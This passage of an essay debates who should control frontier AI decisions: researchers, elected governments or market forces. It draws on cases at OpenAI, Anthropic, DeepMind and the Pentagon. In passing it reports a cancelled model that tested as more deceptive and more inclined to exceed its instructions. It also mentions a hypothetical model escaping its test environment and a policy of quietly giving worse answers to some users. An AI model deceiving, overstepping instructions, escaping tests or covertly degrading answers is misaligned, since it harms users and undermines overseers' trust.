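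Christiano joined despite his concerns, writing in his statement that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. By November he put the next year's risk at about 10%, and he said of AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In an interview that month, speaking as a private citizen, he wanted the pause to last until companies could secure their models and research secrets (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*). He evidently still feels free to criticize the industry while holding the seat. But the committee's clearest power is over releases, and a company can do a lot of dangerous research without releasing anything.

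It is also hard to tell how the veto would work against determined executives. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly on tests of whether it behaved as people intended. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The researchers' results mattered, but Jackson treats the cancellation as OpenAI's own decision, so the case doesn't show how a committee's veto would work when management disagrees.

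Outside auditors make it possible to use researchers' expertise without relying on a company's own employees. In October 2026 Anthropic gave evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own staff (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). It provided six METR employees with company equipment and space in its offices, but kept the right to demand redactions (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

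METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still tell readers that there were redactions and whether they affected important findings. The conclusions were not especially flattering to Anthropic, which was developing its AI systems twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for a slowdown (ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026)).

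Auditors like these can tell the public that something is wrong, but they can't stop it. Their access also began as a promise by Amodei, which Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and a company can withdraw a promise more easily than a legal right. California has started to give outside auditing a firmer legal basis. Lau and colleagues report that two laws Newsom signed in September set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors.

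### Equity, numbers and disagreement

The main objection to giving researchers more authority is that they are a small group with fortunes at stake, who don't represent the public and don't agree with one another.

Employees' financial stake in their company is a serious problem for this view. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and a great many of its own researchers would fail that standard. The Brookings author thinks staff have less reason than executives to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. That may be true when staff are compared with a founder who has billions, but a researcher whose savings are mostly company stock could lose nearly everything if a delayed release sank the price. Kokotajlo was willing to risk his equity, but nobody knows how many of his colleagues had the same worries and signed the agreement.

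Defenders can fairly reply that the executives and investors who now make the decisions also hold equity, often far more than researchers do. Adding researchers would neither create the conflict of interest nor remove it. A company could require a staff director to sell all their shares before taking the seat, but it might then get few volunteers.

The AI community Belfield described was concentrated in company and university laboratories in the United States and Europe, and its members went to the same few conferences. That researchers are so few and unusual matters a lot when they vote on how much risk everyone else should bear, but hardly at all when one of them reports that a model has escaped its test environment, because the report is either right or wrong. It is therefore a weak objection to protected reporting channels and outside audits, and a much stronger one to board seats and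 vetoes.

Researchers also disagree with one another. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, while Christiano, who was also alarmed, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Disagreement weakens a threat to walk out, since the threat only works if enough people would go. It is less of a problem for formal authority, because staff who disagree can still elect a representative by majority vote. But the representative would speak for one group of researchers, and the company could still find plenty of others who thought the release was fine.

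## The view that elected institutions should decide, however able the experts

Suppose the researchers at an AI company elected their wisest colleague to its board, and she also turned out to be a superb politician. Her decisions could affect everyone outside the company, though none of them would have voted for her. People who want elected institutions to decide think her talent would make her a valuable adviser, and perhaps a good candidate for office, but wouldn't give her a mandate to choose for everyone else.

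### Dahl's argument against guardianship

Robert Dahl, who taught political science at Yale, argued for this view in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He used a hard example, nuclear strategy. The subject is technical, most voters know little about it, and a mistake could kill hundreds of millions of people, so it looks like the strongest case for leaving a decision to experts.

Dahl starts from the premise that governing takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge. Every nuclear strategy, for example, depends on some answer to whether a government may threaten to kill the people of a city in order to deter an attack. A physicist can't work that out from physics, even if she can estimate how many of them a warhead would kill.

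Dahl then argued that experts have no special claim to moral judgement. Years of work on a narrow subject don't make anyone wiser about what is worth dying for, and the Scientific Panel of 1945 itself disclaimed any special competence in politics. A defender of guardianship could instead look for rulers with superior moral knowledge, as Plato did. Dahl replied that no agreed test for such knowledge exists, so the public would have no good way to pick the guardians or to notice that it had picked badly.

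Even the technical part of governing takes more than technical knowledge, because the facts are often uncertain and somebody has to choose between, say, a small chance of disaster and a near-certain moderate loss. Paul Christiano can estimate the chance that people will lose control of AI, but that estimate doesn't determine how large a chance is worth taking. Dahl also worried that guardians might not want the public good, or might stop wanting it once nobody could remove them. People without power have usually found that the powerful overlook their interests.

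The public can delegate a great deal to experts, including the design of warheads, just as patients let surgeons operate on them, as long as it can take the decisions back. Dahl objected to giving up final control.

The argument rests mainly on its claim about moral judgement, which is hard to fault. It is weaker on who counts as the public. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026, and that Indian developers lost access to them overnight. Those developers had no say in American elections or in how Anthropic is run. If AI is as dangerous as many of its makers think, most of the people at risk live in countries where nobody trains a leading model, and neither the AI companies nor an American president has a mandate from them.

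### Advising, advocating and framing

Even if experts shouldn't decide, they still have to advise, and some ways of advising are more honest than others. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke compared them to ways of helping a visitor who wants dinner. An "issue advocate" narrows the choice by telling the visitor which restaurant to go to. An "honest broker" widens or clarifies the choice by describing all the restaurants in town, with their prices and menus, and lets the visitor decide.

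Pielke thought a democracy needs both issue advocates and honest brokers. He objected to advocates who hide their advocacy, which he called stealth issue advocacy. A researcher who tells a parliamentary committee "I think you should ban this, and here is why" is an open advocate. If she says that science requires a ban, she is presenting her own view of acceptable risk as a scientific finding, and the committee may not notice.

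Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, has raised a difficulty that even an honest broker can't avoid. Somebody has to define the problem before anyone lists the options, and scientists tend to define it so that only scientists can solve it. She and two colleagues made this complaint in 2015 about the Asilomar meeting of 1975, where biologists treated gene splicing mainly as a question of laboratory safety. The same thing could easily happen with AI. People who think the main problem is making a model do what its developers intend will naturally turn to machine learning researchers, but those who think it is who gets rich from AI might do better to consult tax lawyers and trade unions.

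This is a good reason to include other people in setting the agenda, but it doesn't show that the scientists' definition is wrong. An engineer who would be paid to repair a bridge may still be right that it is about to fall.

AI companies can do more than advise, because they can build their preferences into their products. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, an essay from July 2026, the computer scientist Andy Konwinski describes a policy Anthropic had adopted under which its product could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be using it to train competing AI systems. Researchers objected that the company was changing the model's behaviour without telling anyone, and it backed down. Konwinski thought the reversal did not address the problem, which was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make." He argued that a company that controls access to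 the most advanced technology can start to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder.

Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he describes many of the companies' leaders as thoughtful. But he thinks good intentions can't replace a system of government. He proposes a "research commons", funded by public and philanthropic money, that would let scientists work on frontier models without joining a private company. This would spread power among more experts, which offers some protection against any one of them, but it wouldn't give the public a vote. Dahl's question about who authorised the experts would apply to the commons too. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, is also among the people who would use it.

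### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best recent test of this view is a dispute over two contract clauses. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, on looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for instance. But the terms still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see what the Pentagon did with the model.

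In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. One section of his memorandum was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who used to lead research at OpenAI, gave different kinds of reason for them. He argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he mainly argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic's researchers are well placed to judge Claude's reliability, although someone else should decide how many errors a weapon is allowed to make. His point about surveillance is closer to an argument for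 a new law, which is Congress's responsibility.

Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave" and offered them with "tremendous respect and deference". Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Both claims may be true, but in Pielke's terms an adviser ought to separate them, because the Pentagon had good reason to defer to Anthropic about the model's behaviour but no particular reason to defer to the company's values.

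On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them and who would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs, to get Claude without the limits. Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026).

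Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed how much the company had done for national security and agreed that the government, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But he said some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do, and that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" allow them.

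President Trump answered the next afternoon, before the deadline. He wrote that "WE will decide the fate of our Country", rather than a company whose leaders had "no idea what the real World is all about". He was accusing them of both naivety and having no mandate. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said the decision belonged to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work.

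The formal notice that reached Anthropic on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it did not affect the vast majority of customers and that the company would go to court. That same morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

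In late February several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their own leaders to refuse the same two uses Anthropic had refused. Employees of both companies then submitted court briefs supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists these briefs, dated 13 March and 22 April, alongside others from retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges. Someone who believes elected institutions should decide has no reason to object to any of this, because the signatories were trying to persuade their employers and a court, which were free to disagree.

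### Did Anthropic claim a veto?

The government's best argument is that a supplier embedded in military systems has more power than an ordinary seller who turns down a customer. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, wrote the only brief supporting the government in the Washington appeal. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to one that embeds itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He thinks the terms of war should be set by "those most accountable to the American people".

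Two incidents gave this view some force. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. An officer would understandably object to that. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei told the Pentagon before the February announcements that the company had no objection to that use.

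But the veto was weak. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had plenty of them. When a company refuses to let its product be used for something, the government can still use another company's. Anthropic wasn't deciding whether the United States would have autonomous weapons, so its refusal wasn't guardianship in Dahl's sense. It would come much closer if one company had the only model good enough for the job, or if all the capable companies agreed to refuse.

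The phrase "all lawful uses" is also more democratic than it may sound, because it leaves the limits to lawmakers. Congress could ban both disputed uses, and the Pentagon would have to comply. Anthropic's answer, that the law hasn't caught up, is plausible, but it amounts to saying that a company the public didn't choose should fill the gap until Congress does.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, according to the legal journalist Roger Parloff, and ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything on 27 August. Lin found that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The law in that case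 concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin pointed out that the government was still discussing uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a saboteur.

A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The designation under the other law, passed in 2018, was still in force. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good motives were no defence. The majority also found no retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for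 its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential" and not for its campaigning for AI regulation.

The majority said that courts owe the Pentagon more deference on national security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the result a potentially coercive tool for federal buyers. CCIA, a technology trade body, supported Anthropic in the case, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had much the same worry. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, and she described the choice now facing Anthropic's replacement: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

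Trump and Hegseth claimed to speak for the people, but the power they used came from Congress, and four federal judges disagreed about whether Congress had given it to them for this purpose. An elected government has a strong claim to decide what its army buys, but its claim to ruin a supplier that declines to sell is much weaker, and Dahl's argument doesn't support ruining one.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The matter was still open in late November, but Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had already shifted about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. In June a presidential memorandum had also barred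 suppliers from disabling or modifying a model that soldiers depend on unless the government approves.

### Ignorance, secrecy and the right to refuse

One reply to the democratic view is that governments don't know enough to decide, and the Pentagon's own case is an example. Michael warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, perhaps through a hidden "backdoor". But Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and in California the government backed away from the claim. Officials had taken a drastic step partly because of a mistake that an engineer could have corrected. The appeals court relied on a sounder point, that the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train them.

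This is an argument for better advice, which governments can pay for. Congress had its own staff to study new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment, until it closed the office in 1995. People without scientific training can also learn a lot if they have time. In June 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, held a hearing on gene-splicing research at Harvard and MIT. "No one person or group has a monopoly on the interests at stake," he said. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* describes how a local board then met twice a week through the autumn, listened to the scientists and asked for stricter safeguards than the federal ones. The city passed its rules the following February and later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

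That took eight months, and AI companies move faster. Anthropic announced Mythos less than six weeks after Hegseth's deadline passed. A city could also threaten to ban the research until the board had finished, but no public body has yet threatened a frontier AI company with such a ban.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because voters can't hold anyone to account for what they never hear about. Dahl knew this, and he spends much of his book complaining that Americans had already handed nuclear weapons to a small group of guardians, by which he meant presidents, officials and their advisers. According to Issues in Science and Technology, the postwar system of nuclear classification became "a cudgel with which to silence critics". The Pentagon's use of Claude is partly classified, and Hegseth didn't explain in his letters to Congress about Anthropic what milder measures he had considered.

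Secrecy weakens the Pentagon's claim to be carrying out the public's wishes, but it doesn't give that claim to Anthropic, which also keeps many secrets. People who have security clearances and don't answer to the defense secretary, such as judges and members of congressional committees, are better placed to check what the military does. Congressional committees have often done this badly, but voters can at least replace their members.

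The last reply is that a government can't make researchers work for it. The Defense Production Act can compel a company to supply a product, but it can't stop the people who make the product from resigning, and nobody has found a way to compel people to have good ideas. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the clash, and that any deal an AI company makes with Washington will also have to satisfy the company's top scientists.

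People who think elected institutions should decide can readily accept that experts may refuse to take part. Citizens have a right to decide what their government does, but that right has never included any particular person's help in doing it. Refusal becomes a way of governing only when so many people refuse that nobody is left to do the work. That was far from true in February 2026, when OpenAI and xAI had agreed to Pentagon contracts and Hegseth could therefore replace Anthropic without persuading any of its researchers.

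## The view that money and competition decide, whatever the experts' skill

Hegseth could replace Anthropic in 2026 because several other AI companies wanted the work. People who favour the structural explanation think most disputes between technical staff and the powerful end this way. If one company refuses, a competitor takes the contract, and it hardly matters how well the first company argued.

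On this view, money and competition can limit what AI researchers do even if nobody involved is naive or especially greedy. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of computers, and very few people will pay for those without asking for something back. So the researchers sell shares, or the whole company, to somebody who wants a return and eventually some control. Researchers who keep control still have competitors. If they hold back a product because it might be dangerous, they may lose customers, staff and investors to a company that releases a similar one.

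If this view is right, we should expect researchers to lose control when their work needs more capital than they can raise on their own terms, and those who keep control to end up behaving much like their rivals.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. In *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources, Hodson reports that Hassabis didn't need to sell. He had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. But he wanted Google's money and computers, and after negotiating for much of 2013 he thought he could have them without giving up control.

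Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), makes the sale look more like a necessity. According to the summary in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis knew when he sold that the race would go to whoever could afford to stay in it. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and also spoke to critics and rivals, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page on the book. Hassabis may well have understood the importance of money in 2013, but a founder would also like to remember selling his company for that reason.

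The founders got two unusual conditions. Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and surveillance. The two companies also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract drawn up by senior London barristers. According to Hodson, it gave an Ethics Board that included all three founders control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if anyone ever built it. One of Hodson's sources thought this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against Google.

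On paper, the contract was a remarkable concession from a buyer. But it covered a technology that didn't exist, and in the meantime Google, as the only shareholder, kept control of DeepMind's budget. The contract was also secret for about five years, so no outsider could complain if Google ignored it.

DeepMind soon depended heavily on its owner, Alphabet. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Hassabis still had leverage, because many of his researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google, and successes like AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, brought Google good publicity. Larry Page, who ran Alphabet, was also sympathetic to him. Snow would have called this court politics, and its usual weakness is that it depends on the ally staying in power. Page stepped down in December 2019.

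DeepMind's health work had already shown that its oversight arrangements were fragile. Suleyman had set up an independent panel to scrutinise an app that warned hospital doctors when patients were getting worse. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over the team behind the app, and the panel ended with the move.

DeepMind's founders asked Google for more independence. One idea was a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, says Google thought the idea made no sense after it had invested so much money. A council mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. DeepMind replied that it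 had explored various structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy".

*Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's biography, partly supports the naivety explanation. It describes Suleyman as the founder who pushed hardest for a safety board but lacked the political skill to get it. Perhaps he did lack that skill, but by 2021 a better politician would probably have lost too. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and was covering its losses, which had reached £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. The founders' only serious threat was to leave and take their researchers with them. Anthropic's founders were doing that at the time, but Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, less than a fifth of DeepMind's 2019 loss.

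If political skill could have changed DeepMind's fate, it would have been in 2013, when the founders were in a much stronger position because they had money and Facebook was also interested in buying the company. They could have asked for the right to appoint some of DeepMind's directors, or for an option to separate on a fixed date. Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether Google would have agreed.

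After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google wanted products quickly. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's judgement that ChatGPT's success ended the incentives to go gradually. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. He gained formal authority over many more people, but his unit was now central to Google's business and so even less likely to separate from the company.

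The ban on military work also ended. When Google dropped its pledge about weapons in February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Google let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. This seems to support the structural view strongly, but Hassabis may have changed his mind about military work, in which case it would be odd to say that money overruled him.

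On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was becoming less separate from Google. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

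### OpenAI's change of form

OpenAI's founders, who included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if one company controlled AGI. By 2017 they had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) recounts.

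The founders agreed about the pressure for money, though about little else. In December 2018 Musk emailed the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". But their dispute is hard to explain with a crude version of the view that money decides. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million, by Michigan Public's figure, and was far richer than the other founders. They still refused his request for control. They did so well over a year before Microsoft first invested, so they were taking a real risk.

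In 2019 they created the for-profit arm and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, so $10 million could become $1 billion. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board still controlled the company. Microsoft put in $1 billion that year and $13 billion in total by 2023. These were very good terms for researchers who needed so much money, and the public stood to get the rest if AGI turned out to be as valuable as the founders expected.

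The limit lasted six years. In 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI but could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure. OpenAI abolished the limit that October. Afterward the nonprofit held about 26% of the company and Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*.

Investors didn't get everything they wanted, though. OpenAI's plan of December 2024 would have left the nonprofit with almost no control over the business. The final version kept the nonprofit's right to appoint directors and its safety committee's veto, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California insisted. They had a say because state law makes attorneys general responsible for charities, and OpenAI had started as one. That choice had looked naive about money, but it gave public officials influence over the company ten years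 later. Nobody had comparable influence over Google when it ended the talks with DeepMind.

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. He wanted both men removed, the restructuring undone and as much as $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. After a three-week trial, a jury deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late.

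The jury decided only that the three-year time limit had run out, not whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (quoted in Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk called the judge an activist and said he would appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The Next Web points out that the verdict also leaves open whether donors can challenge this kind of conversion.

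The evidence from the trial is more useful here than the verdict. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his journal that OpenAI couldn't credibly claim to be committed to the nonprofit if it was going to become a benefit corporation a few months later. Gonzalez Rogers cited the entry in January 2026 when she let the case go to trial. The entry records one founder's private thoughts during an argument, so it can't establish what the group had decided. But it shows that Brockman saw the conflict between the mission and the money more than a year before the for-profit arm existed, so it is hard to call him naive about it.

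His journal doesn't prove the structural view either, because people who believe they must take investors' money may do the same things as people who want to be rich. OpenAI's leaders said, correctly, that they needed capital to pursue the mission, but the restructuring also helped make the company very valuable.

### Anthropic as a test

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI and kept control of the company they started. Amazon and Google own large stakes in it but have no general vote. So if Anthropic behaves like its rivals, its investors' votes aren't the reason, which makes it a better test of the second prediction than DeepMind or OpenAI.

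Much of Anthropic's conduct fits the prediction. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but held it back for safety research because it didn't want to speed up the race. It began selling Claude in March 2023, less than four months after its competitor OpenAI released ChatGPT, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Anthropic has since released many of the most capable models available, and by METR's assessment its development was still speeding up in October 2026.

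Money and competition also changed Anthropic's behaviour. In July 2025 Wired published a memo in which Dario Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the Gulf states. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, but said it was much harder to stay at the frontier without their capital. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told Time that it made little sense for one company to keep such promises while its competitors were "blazing ahead". His reasoning closely matches the structural view. Jacob Coxon also complained about racing when he resigned in September 2026.

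Yet Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance when OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals for classified military use. Nolan calls it "the only outlier". Anthropic could afford to lose the contract it was risking, which was worth at most $200 million. But Hegseth had threatened a much wider ban before the company gave its answer, and it couldn't have known how far he would go.

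Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 it lobbied to narrow SB 1047, a California safety bill, by removing a new state agency that would set safety rules and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had happened. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the law that protects some AI whistleblowers. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, while Brockman has helped to fund a rival group that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic's critics answer that a rich company can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small one can, so supporting regulation may also be good for its business.

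Anthropic has differed from its rivals mainly where doing so didn't threaten its position as a leading AI developer. It lost some customers by turning down two military uses, but its models stayed just as good. A safety law doesn't put it at a disadvantage, because its competitors have to follow the law too. But it has mostly matched their pace of development, since slowing down would have meant falling behind. This supports a narrower version of the structural view: competition largely determines how fast companies move, but the people in charge still have real discretion over what they sell and to whom.

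Amodei could reply that the company was right to keep pace with competitors, since a careful company that falls behind has no influence. He may be right. DeepMind's founders hoped for much the same when they sold to Google, and so did OpenAI's when they set up the for-profit arm.

### Telling structure from skill

The need for capital explains much of why all three companies moved away from their founders' early promises, but it explains less well why the founders got such different terms. All three groups needed computers on a scale that few organisations could provide. DeepMind sold all its shares to one of those organisations. OpenAI took billions from Microsoft while its nonprofit board kept control, and Anthropic persuaded Amazon and Google to buy shares without general voting rights.

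Political skill could explain this, since Anthropic's founders had watched OpenAI's arrangements from inside and knew what they wanted to avoid. But the market had also changed enough by 2023 that a mediocre negotiator might have got better terms than a brilliant one could in 2014. Amazon and Google were competing to fund Anthropic, and competition authorities had become suspicious of large technology companies that bought promising small ones.

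The richest company doesn't always win either, because it can make bad decisions about how to use its money. In March 2026, Axios described DeepMind as ahead in the financing race because its parent had enormous amounts of cash. That summer Google repeatedly missed its deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI. One of its engineers told Nolan that management had been preoccupied with search and chat and hadn't given enough priority to coding.

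People who followed the Musk trial disagreed about how much individuals matter. Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI would probably continue "even if it isn't OpenAI". Sarah Kreps of Cornell was struck by how much the future of AI depended on a very small group of people and their rivalries. Both could be right if someone was going to build these models anyway but it still mattered who built them first and what they had promised.

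The structural view also risks becoming impossible to refute. When researchers lose, its supporters can attribute the loss to money, and when researchers win, they can say that the people with money didn't care about the issue. To avoid this, somebody has to say beforehand what evidence would count against the view.

Records of the negotiations would be the best evidence of whether skill mattered. If Google's papers from 2013 showed that it would have walked away rather than let DeepMind's founders appoint directors, then more skill couldn't have got them much more. If they showed that Google's executives expected the founders to ask and were relieved when they didn't, the founders made a serious mistake. Comparing companies that raised money in the same year with similar prospects would also help. If their terms followed the number of interested investors, that would support the view that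 money and competition decide. If founders in equally strong positions got very different terms, skill or luck would be the better explanation.

The best test of the second prediction would be a case where a company loses its lead by holding back. Suppose Anthropic's founders kept a finished model off the market for a year because they thought it unsafe, while a competitor sold one just as good and took their customers. That would be strong evidence that control by researchers makes a difference even under competition. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is partial evidence of this kind, but it was one release, and OpenAI's researchers don't control the company.

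Jeff Dean's new company may provide another test. Dean, then Google's chief scientist, left on the day Hassabis changed jobs, though Google said the moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). He and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. He told the New York Times that being outside a public company would let the team make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Few people know better what happened to DeepMind, so Dean can't easily claim to be unaware of the politics. But Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power. On the structural view, Dean's freedom will shrink once he needs more computing power than Alphabet will provide on the present terms.

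## The atomic scientists, 1945 to 1954

Comparing several attempts by the same people makes it easier to separate the effect of their political skill from that of the structure they worked within. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, fought three large political battles in ten years. In 1945 some of them tried and failed to stop the United States from dropping the bomb on Japanese cities without warning. That autumn they opposed a War Department bill that would have left the Army with strong control over atomic research, and they won. In 1949 their most senior colleagues advised against a programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them, and in 1954 the government revoked the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led them.

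The atomic scientists were good at politics by October 1945, which makes it harder to attribute their defeat that summer to a lack of political skill.

### Szilard and Byrnes

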